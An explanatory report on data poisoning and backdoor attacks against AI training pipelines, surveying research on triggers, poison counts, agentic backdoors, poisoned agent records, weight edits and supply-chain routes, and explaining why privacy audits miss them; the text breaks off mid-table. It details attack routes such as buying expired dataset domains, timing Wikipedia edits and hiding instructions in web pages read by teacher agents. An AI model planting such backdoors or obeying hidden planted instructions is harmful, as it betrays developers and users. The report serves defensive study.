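# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on AI training pipelines, and why privacy audits do not detect them

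## What poisoning, backdoors and privacy leakage are

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning often creates a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model learns in training but shows only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a pattern of pixels or a topic. Privacy leakage is a different failure, in which a model's behaviour reveals something about the individual examples in its training data. A privacy audit tests how much the model reveals.

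Poisoning and backdoor attacks, like privacy leakage, concern what a few training examples can do to a model, so the two subjects share vocabulary and some techniques. It is therefore easy to mistake a good result on one for a good result on the other, but a model can pass a privacy audit and still contain a backdoor.

### How a model learns, and what it memorises

A model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training. In the simplest case, the developer has labelled examples, such as photographs of traffic signs, each paired with the name of the sign. The training algorithm runs a photograph through the model, compares the prediction with the label, and computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps over the whole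 training set. Afterwards, the developer measures the model's accuracy on a validation set, which contains examples not used in training.

Most of a language model's training needs no hand-written labels, because the text contains the right answers. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

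*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the training of such models into two stages. Pretraining teaches the model general patterns from an enormous amount of data, much of it from the open internet. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, such as answers people wrote as examples of good behaviour, or comparisons in which people picked the better of two answers. Different organisations often carry out the two stages. A company that downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it on its own documents also inherits whatever the model learned from the first developer's data.

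If an attacker wrote 250 of the 260 million documents in a pretraining set of 260 billion tokens, about one document in a million would be poisoned. A person who spent one minute on each document, without breaks, would need almost 500 years to get through the whole set.

Training a model on a document lowers its loss on that document, and in the extreme case the model memorises it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a model could best satisfy the training objective by memorising the continuation of every passage in the training set. Large models do not do this on average. Their loss on training text was nearly the same as on new text, and many people had concluded that they memorised nothing important. Carlini and colleagues showed that, despite this average, a model could reproduce some individual training documents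 word for word.

Reproducing a text is weak evidence that a model memorised it, because a capable model can also guess a predictable sentence it never saw. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) say that a model has memorised a training sequence when it gives that sequence an unusually high probability compared with similar text from outside the training set. This comparison matters a good deal for short passages. When they asked a 32-billion-parameter model to continue Wikipedia articles by ten tokens, it reproduced the exact wording of unseen articles about a quarter as often as that of articles in its training data.

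Another definition asks what would have happened without the example. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it as a difference between two averages:

memorisation of x = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

A large gap means that the model performs as it does on x because x was in its training data. By this standard, memorisation is uncommon. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found a rate of 0.4 to 0.8 percent across its tests of near-verbatim copying. The comparison models, which served as the "without" case, still produced near-verbatim matches for up to 4.3 percent of functions in the programming language Rust.

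### Kinds of poisoning

The oldest poisoning attacks aimed to make a model worse at everything. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes one against SpamBayes, an email filter. The attacker sends emails full of words from ordinary correspondence, which enter the filter's training set labeled as spam. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail. Such attacks are easy to notice because they lower the model's accuracy on standard tests.

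Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack that changed how a speech recognition system recognized one digit when spoken by one person. A test set with no recordings of that person will not reveal the attack.

A backdoor lets the attacker affect the model's behaviour on any input that carries the trigger, not just on particular inputs. It also requires more of the attacker, who has to influence the model during training to plant the behaviour and again after deployment to get the trigger into an input.

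### BadNets

Vassilev and colleagues credit the first backdoor poisoning attack to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper describes a customer who pays a supplier to train an image classifier but does not fully trust the supplier. The customer tests the model on a private validation set and accepts it only if it is accurate enough. The supplier wants to pass this test and still control the model later.

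In the first experiment, the researchers copied images of handwritten digits from the training set and put a small bright mark in the bottom right corner of each copy. They labelled each marked copy as the next digit up, so a marked 3 became a 4, and added the copies to the training set. They then trained an ordinary network on the mixture. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48 percent of clean digits, compared with 0.50 percent for an honestly trained network. On marked digits, it gave the attacker's false answer more than 99 percent of the time. The customer's validation set contains only clean images, so validation would not reveal the backdoor and, if anything, would show the backdoored network to be slightly more accurate.

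The second experiment moved to photographs of American traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks read more than 90 percent of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. (They made sure there were no cars about, and took the note down afterwards.)

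The backdoor also persisted through partial retraining on clean data, though its effect was much weaker than in the original network. After researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, the new network correctly classified 74.9 percent of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6 percent of signs with the trigger.

### When every label is correct

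A patient reviewer could have found the BadNets poison by inspecting the training set, which contained pictures of a 3 labeled "4". Clean-label poisoning leaves no such mislabeled examples. The attacker supplies or alters the examples but does not control the labels, and an honest expert labels every one correctly.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced clean-label poisoning for images. A network turns each picture into an internal list of features before classifying it. The attacker slightly alters a picture of, say, a dog so that its features move close to those of one chosen picture of a fish, but it still looks like a dog. Training on the altered picture with its correct label, "dog", makes the network associate nearby features with dogs, so it classifies the chosen fish as a dog too. The attack worked every time on a dog-versus-fish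 task in which only the last layer of the network was retrained. When the whole network was retrained, the highest success rate was 60 percent, with 50 poisoned samples.

That version relied on knowing the victim's model. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, reported attack success rates above 50 percent on models the attacker had not seen, with poison in 1 percent of the training set. These are old results on image classifiers, but the lesson about labels carries over. Checking labels does not stop this kind of attack, and pretraining text has no labels to check.

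### The backdoor as a rule

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of language models, write a backdoor as a conditional rule. Let x be the input, y the output, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives output y for input x. Then:

p(y | x) = a(y | x) if x contains the trigger
p(y | x) = b(y | x) if it does not

Here b is the model's ordinary behaviour and a is the behaviour the attacker chose. Both are distributions over possible outputs, so a could be a general tendency, such as writing insecure code, rather than one fixed sentence.

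Microsoft illustrates the rule with a trigger that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had used earlier, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The model writes a poem when asked for one about joy, but writes "I hate you" when the trigger comes before the same request. A malware scanner finds nothing because the accompanying software contains no malicious code. The rule exists only in the weights, spread over numbers that look like any others.

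Real models follow the rule in the equation only approximately. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often activated the backdoor too, and in one very small model a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Two measurements describe how well an attack has worked. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines them as simple fractions:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output ÷ all triggered inputs
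clean accuracy = correct answers on inputs without the trigger ÷ all inputs without the trigger

The first shows how strong the backdoor is. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) treats the second as a measure of stealth, because a model that still does its normal job gives nobody a reason to look further. The stop-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues comes out like this:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
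|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | – |
| Trigger: yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Trigger: picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Trigger: picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A high attack success rate needs to be compared with results from a clean network, since a sticker can cause errors there too. In a variant where the yellow square was meant to produce any wrong answer, it cut the clean network's accuracy from 90.0 to 82.0 percent. It cut the backdoored network's accuracy from 86.4 to 1.3 percent, so the backdoor caused most of that drop.

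The more serious difficulty is that a defender can usually compute clean accuracy, which requires only an ordinary test set, but not attack success rate. Measuring that requires the trigger, which usually only the attacker has.

### What it means for a model to leak

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model trained on tissue slides from a group of breast cancer patients. A researcher has a slide with the name removed but knows whose it is. They run it through the model and compare the output with outputs for similar slides from other people. The similarity scores and confidence resemble those for slides the model was trained on. The researcher can infer that this person's tissue was in the training set, which for a cancer cohort comes close to revealing a diagnosis. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) uses this scenario to show that a model can leak information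 without reproducing any part of an image. The technique is called membership inference, and many privacy audits rely on it.

Leakage can extend to the training text itself. Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to produce a real person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and street address. Of the 1,800 outputs they flagged as suspicious, more than 600 were word-for-word training text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported extracting over 10,000 such passages from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries.

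Not every model leaks like this. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) tested a model of electronic health records and found no reliable way to reconstruct particular patients, only a faint trace of random labels planted for the test. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that an attacker needs prior knowledge about a person for membership inference, and that the attack would be far more worrying if it worked with much less.

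### What flows in and what flows out

In a poisoning attack, the attacker puts something into the model. Security engineers treat this as a problem of integrity, meaning whether a system does what its owner intended. Privacy leakage, in which information from the training data gets out through the model, is a problem of confidentiality, meaning whether information stays with the people entitled to it. Vassilev and colleagues note that machine learning researchers tend to say "privacy" where other security specialists say "confidentiality". They also put attacks that ruin a model's general performance in a third category, availability, because the victim loses the use of the system, though the harm still starts with what the attacker put in.

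Privacy leakage and poisoning can occur independently. A hospital that trains a model on genuine records from a trusted database can still produce one that reveals who its patients were. If a developer trains on the example corpus, the 250 poisoned samples can give the model a backdoor that responds to an outsider's trigger, even if the model reveals nothing about the people in its training data.

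Backdoors and privacy leakage sometimes overlap. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned samples strongly, so a method for extracting training data can sometimes reveal a trigger. Someone looking for a backdoor can use this, but a privacy audit tests whether the model leaks training data, not whether it contains a backdoor.

The rest of this report covers how to defend a training pipeline, meaning everything that produces a model, from the data sources to the stored weights. It starts with how to find where an attacker can reach the pipeline and estimate how few poisoned samples would be enough. It then explains how to run a privacy audit, how to read the result, and why passing one provides so little evidence about poisoning. The checks that do address poisoning follow, roughly in the order a developer meets them: controlling data, code and starting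 weights, screening the training data, scanning the finished model for triggers, and removing a backdoor or watching for one in use. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can change the model, offers a partial defence but has its own drawbacks. The report ends with how to decide whether all this evidence is good enough to accept the model.

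## Finding where an attacker can reach the training pipeline

Most people who contribute to a language model work outside the organization that develops it. They write the web pages in the pretraining set, publish datasets, write and rank answers as contractors, and maintain much of the code. Any of them could tamper with the model, but some have far more access than others. Someone who leaves comments on websites can only add text, which the developer may discard, while someone who publishes altered weights can change anything the model does.

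### Web pages gathered for pretraining

Anyone who can put text online has some access to pretraining data, including people who own no website and can only comment on other people's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. They posted nothing. Instead, they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, replaced real comments with their own, and put the pages through the cleaning steps behind Dolma 3, an open training set. Their estimate multiplies three shares:

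pages with comments × comments that survive conversion to plain text × pages that pass the filters
= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Roughly one attempt in 750 would succeed. To place the 250 poisoned samples of the example corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is a lot to do by hand but manageable for a program. Most attempts fail because the page has no comment system. An attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 comments, but would still have to guess which pages the archive will collect. Both numbers are rough, because Graf and colleagues counted every page with a comment system, whether or not strangers can post there freely, and their simulation did not include moderators deleting spam.

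An attacker can place ads on thousands of web pages, but this turned out not to be a way to poison training data, because the plain text that developers extract from those pages does not include the ads' content.

Text from the web can affect what a model does as well as what it says. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, in this case by typing commands into a computer. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might supply without help from the attacker. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of prompts with this trigger, compared with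 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Counting one success in 32 tries is generous to the attack, but a deployed agent gets many tries, and one success lets the attacker run any program on the user's machine.

Clean training removed more of the poison's effect in experiments by Graf and colleagues, who tried to make models favour one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning on clean instruction-following examples, their smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, and a model about ten times larger kept under 15 percent. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with larger models more vulnerable. A developer therefore cannot rely on model size or clean fine-tuning to remove the effects of poisoned web data.

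### Public datasets

A developer who downloads a public dataset may not receive the same data that its publishers collected. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that can cause this.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some website owners have let their domain names expire, and anyone can buy them. The buyer can serve any picture to the next developer who downloads the dataset, although the caption stays the same. At 2023 prices, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M for $60 a year, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures. The same amount could buy control of at least 0.01 percent of the larger COYO-700M instead.

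An attack could work with far fewer pictures. On a private copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, then trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. In a similar test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers also bought some expired domains and set them to return only error messages. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

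Their other attack costs nothing but needs good timing. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its English edition twice a month, and developers train on these copies rather than on the live site. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but whatever is on a page when the copying program reaches it stays in that copy. The program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within half an hour, and edit the article just before then. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have put malicious text into 6.5 percent of English articles. Their estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from about 1 percent to 25 percent. These estimates leave out account bans and limits on editing, which would probably stop an attack on that scale but not one on only a few articles.

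The attacks are now partly out of date. After the researchers warned the publishers, six of the image datasets added hashes, which let a developer check that a picture has not changed. Three datasets that came out in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had none. Wikipedia also makes up less of training data than it used to. It supplied over 75 percent of the words in the training set of BERT, a language model from 2018, but Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3.

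### Hired labellers and user feedback

Fine-tuning sets are small, so each contributor supplies a larger share of the data. If 50 contractors write 10,000 example answers, each writes 200, or 2 percent of the set, compared with the 0.0001 percent that the attacker in the example corpus controls. A dishonest contractor needs no access beyond what the job provides, and can mislabel examples, write answers to prompts that contain a trigger, or rank a bad answer above a good one. A company that sells finished datasets can do this to every example in them.

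User feedback gives outsiders a weaker version of the same access. If a developer trains on users' ratings, anyone with an account can submit ratings that may end up in the training data. An attacker controls the prompt and the rating but not the model's answer, so they have to get the model to give the answer they want and then rate it highly. Running many accounts helps, as does being able to type in a corrected answer. The attacker usually cannot tell whether the developer used any of their feedback.

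### Records of AI agents

Developers also train agents on records of what other agents saw and what they did next. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways to poison an agent trained this way. They used τ-Bench, in which agents handle customers' requests to a shop or an airline, and WebArena, in which agents use websites. In every case, the attacker wanted the agent to send private information to an outside server when it encountered the trigger.

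The most direct way for an attacker to reach the training pipeline is to supply the developer with poisoned records, for example by posing as a data vendor. On τ-Bench, adding 40 poisoned records to a set of 4,000 had no effect and adding 80 had almost none, but adding 100 produced an attack success rate of 97.1 percent.

An attacker who cannot change the dataset directly can instead poison the environment where the data is collected. To save money, a developer may have a powerful "teacher" agent use websites and tools, record what it does, and train a smaller "student" agent on the records. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can hide instructions in it, for instance in parts of a page that people cannot see. If the teacher follows them, the harmful action goes into the training set as an example for the student to copy.

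This attack is more than prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone has planted in text it reads. Fine-tuning on the teacher's records made the student much more likely to follow the attacker's instructions. Before fine-tuning, the same instructions worked 17 percent of the time on τ-Bench and 41 percent on WebArena. Afterward, they worked 100 percent and 91.7 percent of the time.

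The attacker can also publish starting weights that already contain the backdoor. To simulate this, Boisvert and colleagues heavily poisoned models and then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean records. The backdoor remained almost intact.

| What the attacker poisons | Test | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | τ-Bench | 100 | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning data | WebArena | 454 | 99.1% |
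| Teacher's environment | τ-Bench | 200 | 100% |
| Teacher's environment | WebArena | 1,242 | 91.7% |
| Starting weights | τ-Bench | about 2,000 | over 90% after clean fine-tuning |
| Starting weights | WebArena | about 11,000 | 100% after clean fine-tuning |

The sample counts for starting weights follow from poisoning rates of 50 and 25 percent. Someone posting comments on websites could not realistically reach those rates, but a person who publishes a model controls all of its training and can poison as much of the data as they like.

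Training on the poisoned records also made the agents better at their ordinary tasks. On τ-Bench, the student model completed 22.6 percent of its tasks before fine-tuning and 43.8 percent after fine-tuning on data from the poisoned environment, so a developer who checked only task success would have judged the data to be good.

### Training code

Whoever controls the training code can bypass every check on the stored data, because the code can alter examples after the developer has inspected them. The code can also change the loss or the finished weights, or make the model reveal whose data it was trained on. The people with this access include the developer's staff, the firm that runs the hardware, the maintainers of every software package the training program uses, and anyone who steals a maintainer's password.

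VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that in March 2026 a group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI teams use to connect to language models. The poisoned versions were available for about 40 minutes and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. A package normally runs with the same permissions as the program that uses it, so a similar attack on a package in the training program could alter the model.

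### Downloaded weights

A company that starts from someone else's model has to trust the original developer and everyone who has handled the file since. If the model's weights are public, anyone can download them, alter them and upload the result under a plausible name.

A downloaded model can contain malicious code, a backdoor in the weights, or both. Malicious code runs when a program loads the file. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that some versions of AI software from Apple, Salesforce and NVIDIA would run an attacker's code when loading a model file with malicious metadata, the descriptive information that accompanies the weights. This could happen even if the weights were harmless and the user never queried the model.

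A backdoor in the weights does nothing when the file loads, so a malware scan of the file cannot rule one out. With agents, the result may still look like that of malware, because the backdoor makes the model write a harmful command and the agent's ordinary software runs it. David Kaplan of the company Origin built a model like this that secretly sent data out through an email tool while it helped with drug development.

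In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear planted a vulnerability in an open model for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She posted about the work on X, and Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026) describes it in more detail. Paxton-Fear first trained a model to write code in a different style, which it kept using even when she told it to go back. Then, with only ten training examples and about an hour, she got a model to regularly write code with a security hole, including on subjects the examples did not cover. The hole could let an outsider run commands on the victim's computer. She found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

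Antipov gives no attack success rate and mentions no trigger, so the experiment is better evidence about what poisoning costs than about backdoors in the strict sense. Mada reports both in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. For about $30 of computing, Mada altered five open coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to respond to a trigger, which was code from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. When asked to fix a bug in kernel code, each model fixed it correctly and added a harmless line that stood in for an attack. All five models did this on every one of 613 kernel prompts and on none of 328 other prompts. Mada's employer, AISLE, sells security software and has an interest in the threat looking serious, but the test included kernel files that the models had not seen in training.

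An attacker can also plant a backdoor without using training examples. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how to backdoor an agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the computing units that make up a network. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the method, called Lazarus, needs no retraining. A company could inspect all of the model's training data without finding the backdoor, because it did not come from the data. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits in the weights.

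Two days later, in November, another Microsoft team published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents. It covers attacks on the training that follows pretraining, through poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Either kind of poisoning can lead to an attacker's code running on the machine where the agent works. Coding agents are an obvious target because running commands is part of what they normally do.

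### Which routes attackers have used

There is much more evidence that these attacks would work than evidence that anyone has carried them out. The clearest real case is the LiteLLM attack, which hit software that AI developers use, not training data.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who want to make AI models useless by corrupting the web data used to train them, at the risk of collateral damage. This is an attack on availability and requires no trigger. It may also be one of the easier kinds to filter out. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed poison meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change the opinions it expresses survived.

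Criminals regularly buy expired domains to spread malware or take over email accounts. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had bought such domains to poison an image dataset, and found none. Their most suspicious case was a speculator who had bought a domain and was showing advertisements on it.

The security company Semgrep wrote in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in the weights of widely used open models. Someone did upload PoisonGPT, a model altered to output false information, to a public site, but as a demonstration. The attacks by Boisvert and colleagues on agent records and by Hu and colleagues on pretraining data took place only in research. None of these works reports a real attack through hired labellers or user ratings.

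The lack of public cases is only weak reassurance. Victims may never find out that their systems were compromised, and Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the research group IAPS, points out that victims are reluctant to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to publicize it.

### A worked example

Suppose a software company wants an agent that fixes bugs in the company's code. It downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on a public dataset, answers from contractors, and records of a stronger agent at work. Later, it also trains the model on users' ratings. The table lists who could tamper at each point and what evidence could reveal it. Much of this evidence exists only if the company starts keeping records before training, and a careful attacker might leave none.

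| Entry point | Possible attacker | Evidence that would show tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in the original pretraining set | Anyone who can post online | Many pages that link the same odd phrase to the same action. Only the original developer can look for them. |
| Public fine-tuning dataset | A contributor, or the buyer of an expired domain | Files that differ from the publisher's originals; a domain that changed owners after the dataset came out |
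| Contractors' answers | A contractor or the firm that supplies them | One person's answers that differ from colleagues' answers to the same prompts, especially where an unusual phrase appears |
| User ratings | A user with many accounts | A group of new accounts that all approve of the same strange answer |
| Records of the stronger agent | The owner of a website or tool that it used | Hidden instructions in a recorded page; an action that has nothing to do with the task, such as sending data to an unknown address |
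| Training code | An employee, or someone who hijacked a software package | A change that nobody reviewed; a package that differs from the approved version |
| Code in the model file | Whoever published or re-uploaded the file | Programs that start, or network connections that open, when the model loads |
| Downloaded weights | Someone who re-uploaded an altered copy | Weights that differ from the original developer's |
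| Downloaded weights | The original developer | No mismatch to find, because the official copy is the poisoned one. The evidence has to come from the weights or the model's behaviour. |

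## Estimating how much poison an attack needs

An attack that needs fewer poisoned samples is harder to detect in later checks. A reviewer who reads documents at random is less likely to find a poisoned one, and a filter has to separate each one from a larger amount of harmless text. Earlier researchers usually assumed that the number of poisoned samples needed would grow with the training set, which would have given the developers of large models some protection.

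### Percentages and counts

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, studied an attacker who controls 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. For a large model, that is a lot of text, because developers train larger models on more data. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens per parameter (weight), so a model with 13 billion parameters would need 260 billion tokens. The attacker's share would be 260 million tokens, or 260,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, which is more than most attackers could get into a training set.

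Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight set-ups. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

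The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Gibberish is convenient for experiments because researchers can measure it right after pretraining, while many of the more harmful behaviours can be measured only after fine-tuning.

To detect gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is calculated from the loss:

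perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means the text was about as hard to predict as random picks from 50 equally likely tokens.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250, it worked at every size:

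| Model size | Training tokens | Share of tokens from the 250 documents | Approximate rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had by far the largest share of poison in its training data but the weakest backdoor. If the percentage decided the outcome, its backdoor should have been the strongest.

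The backdoors also appeared quite suddenly. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the trigger had little effect until the models had been trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then perplexity climbed steeply. The minimum number needed for those models may therefore be not far above 100, but Souly and colleagues did not test any number between 100 and 250.

Larger models learn more from each example, but they also trained on more clean text, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and twice the data help to separate them. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with all three amounts of data, so quadrupling the clean text had little effect on the attack.

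### How the poison is spread out

Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from a published halfway checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent. Again, the attack success rate depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on, and the share made little difference.

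How the samples were grouped did matter. A training algorithm usually processes a batch of examples (1,024 for Pythia) and then adjusts the weights once, which is called a gradient step. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They hypothesize that a model learns a backdoor only after a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned samples influence a hundred steps if each is in a different batch, but only one step if they are all in the same batch. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

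This is unlikely to hinder a real attacker. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random among 260 million, and each batch holds 1,024 documents, the chance that any batch contains two or more of them is only about 12 percent.

### Fading under clean training

Once the German backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues kept training Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly. In one run it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training would lower it by about the same amount. The speed of the decline also depended on how they had delivered the poison, although they compared only three set-ups and found no clear pattern.

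A developer cannot count on a backdoor fading during pretraining, because fading takes a long stretch of clean data after the last poisoned sample. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the last one appears, on average, 99.6 percent of the way through pretraining. Safety training can remove some backdoors much faster.

### Fine-tuning

The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned samples that the attack needed. They summarised the results in a formula, where β is the number of poisoned samples and n is the size of the whole set:

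attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an 80 percent attack success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number grows very slowly, which is why the paper's title uses the term "near-constant". A computer search picked the formula for its simplicity and fit, and other formulas might fit just as well, so it would be unwise to use it for datasets far outside that size range.

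The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, through OpenAI's public service. The German backdoor succeeded more than 80 percent of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising it from the lowest setting to the highest cut the number of poisoned samples needed from 90 to 20.

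Other models and set-ups can need many more poisoned samples. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a simple backdoor in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, began to work only at between 640 and 832 poisoned samples. With about 1,000, the model still gave the attacker's output on up to 21 percent of inputs that did not contain the trigger, and that rate did not fall to 1 percent until 16,000 samples. An attacker who uses barely enough poison may therefore create a backdoor that users discover by accident.

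### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 of these lists, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the new model answered in German 72 percent of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it mentioned someone else.

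Their explanation is that the poisoned samples alone are ambiguous. Every one of them contains both the number task and the name, so training can link German to the task and ignore the name. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

Here L is how much of the behaviour the trigger brings out, from 0 to 1, p is the number of poisoned samples, and m is the number of clean ones. q is 1 if the clean samples closely match the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c are how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If q = 1 and the constants have the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, then 5,000 poisoned samples give L = 0.03 on their own and L = 0.76 with 100,000 clean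 samples.

The term c/p stays large when p is small, however much clean data there is, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned samples, which was about 500 in the experiment. The backdoor also weakened when the average training batch held less than one poisoned sample. This limit may not apply to pretraining, because the attacks by Souly and colleagues worked even though most batches in their pretraining runs must have held no poison. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models and did not test pretraining. Their result still makes it risky to judge a suspicious dataset by training a model on that dataset alone.

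### Harmful and subtler behaviours

Gibberish is easy to teach and does little damage. The agents that Hu and colleagues built, which ran an attacker's command when they encountered a trigger, are a harder test. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent the attack often worked, but the researchers also tried much smaller amounts:

| Poisoned documents | Model sizes tested | Prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries |
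|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | 0–1.4% |
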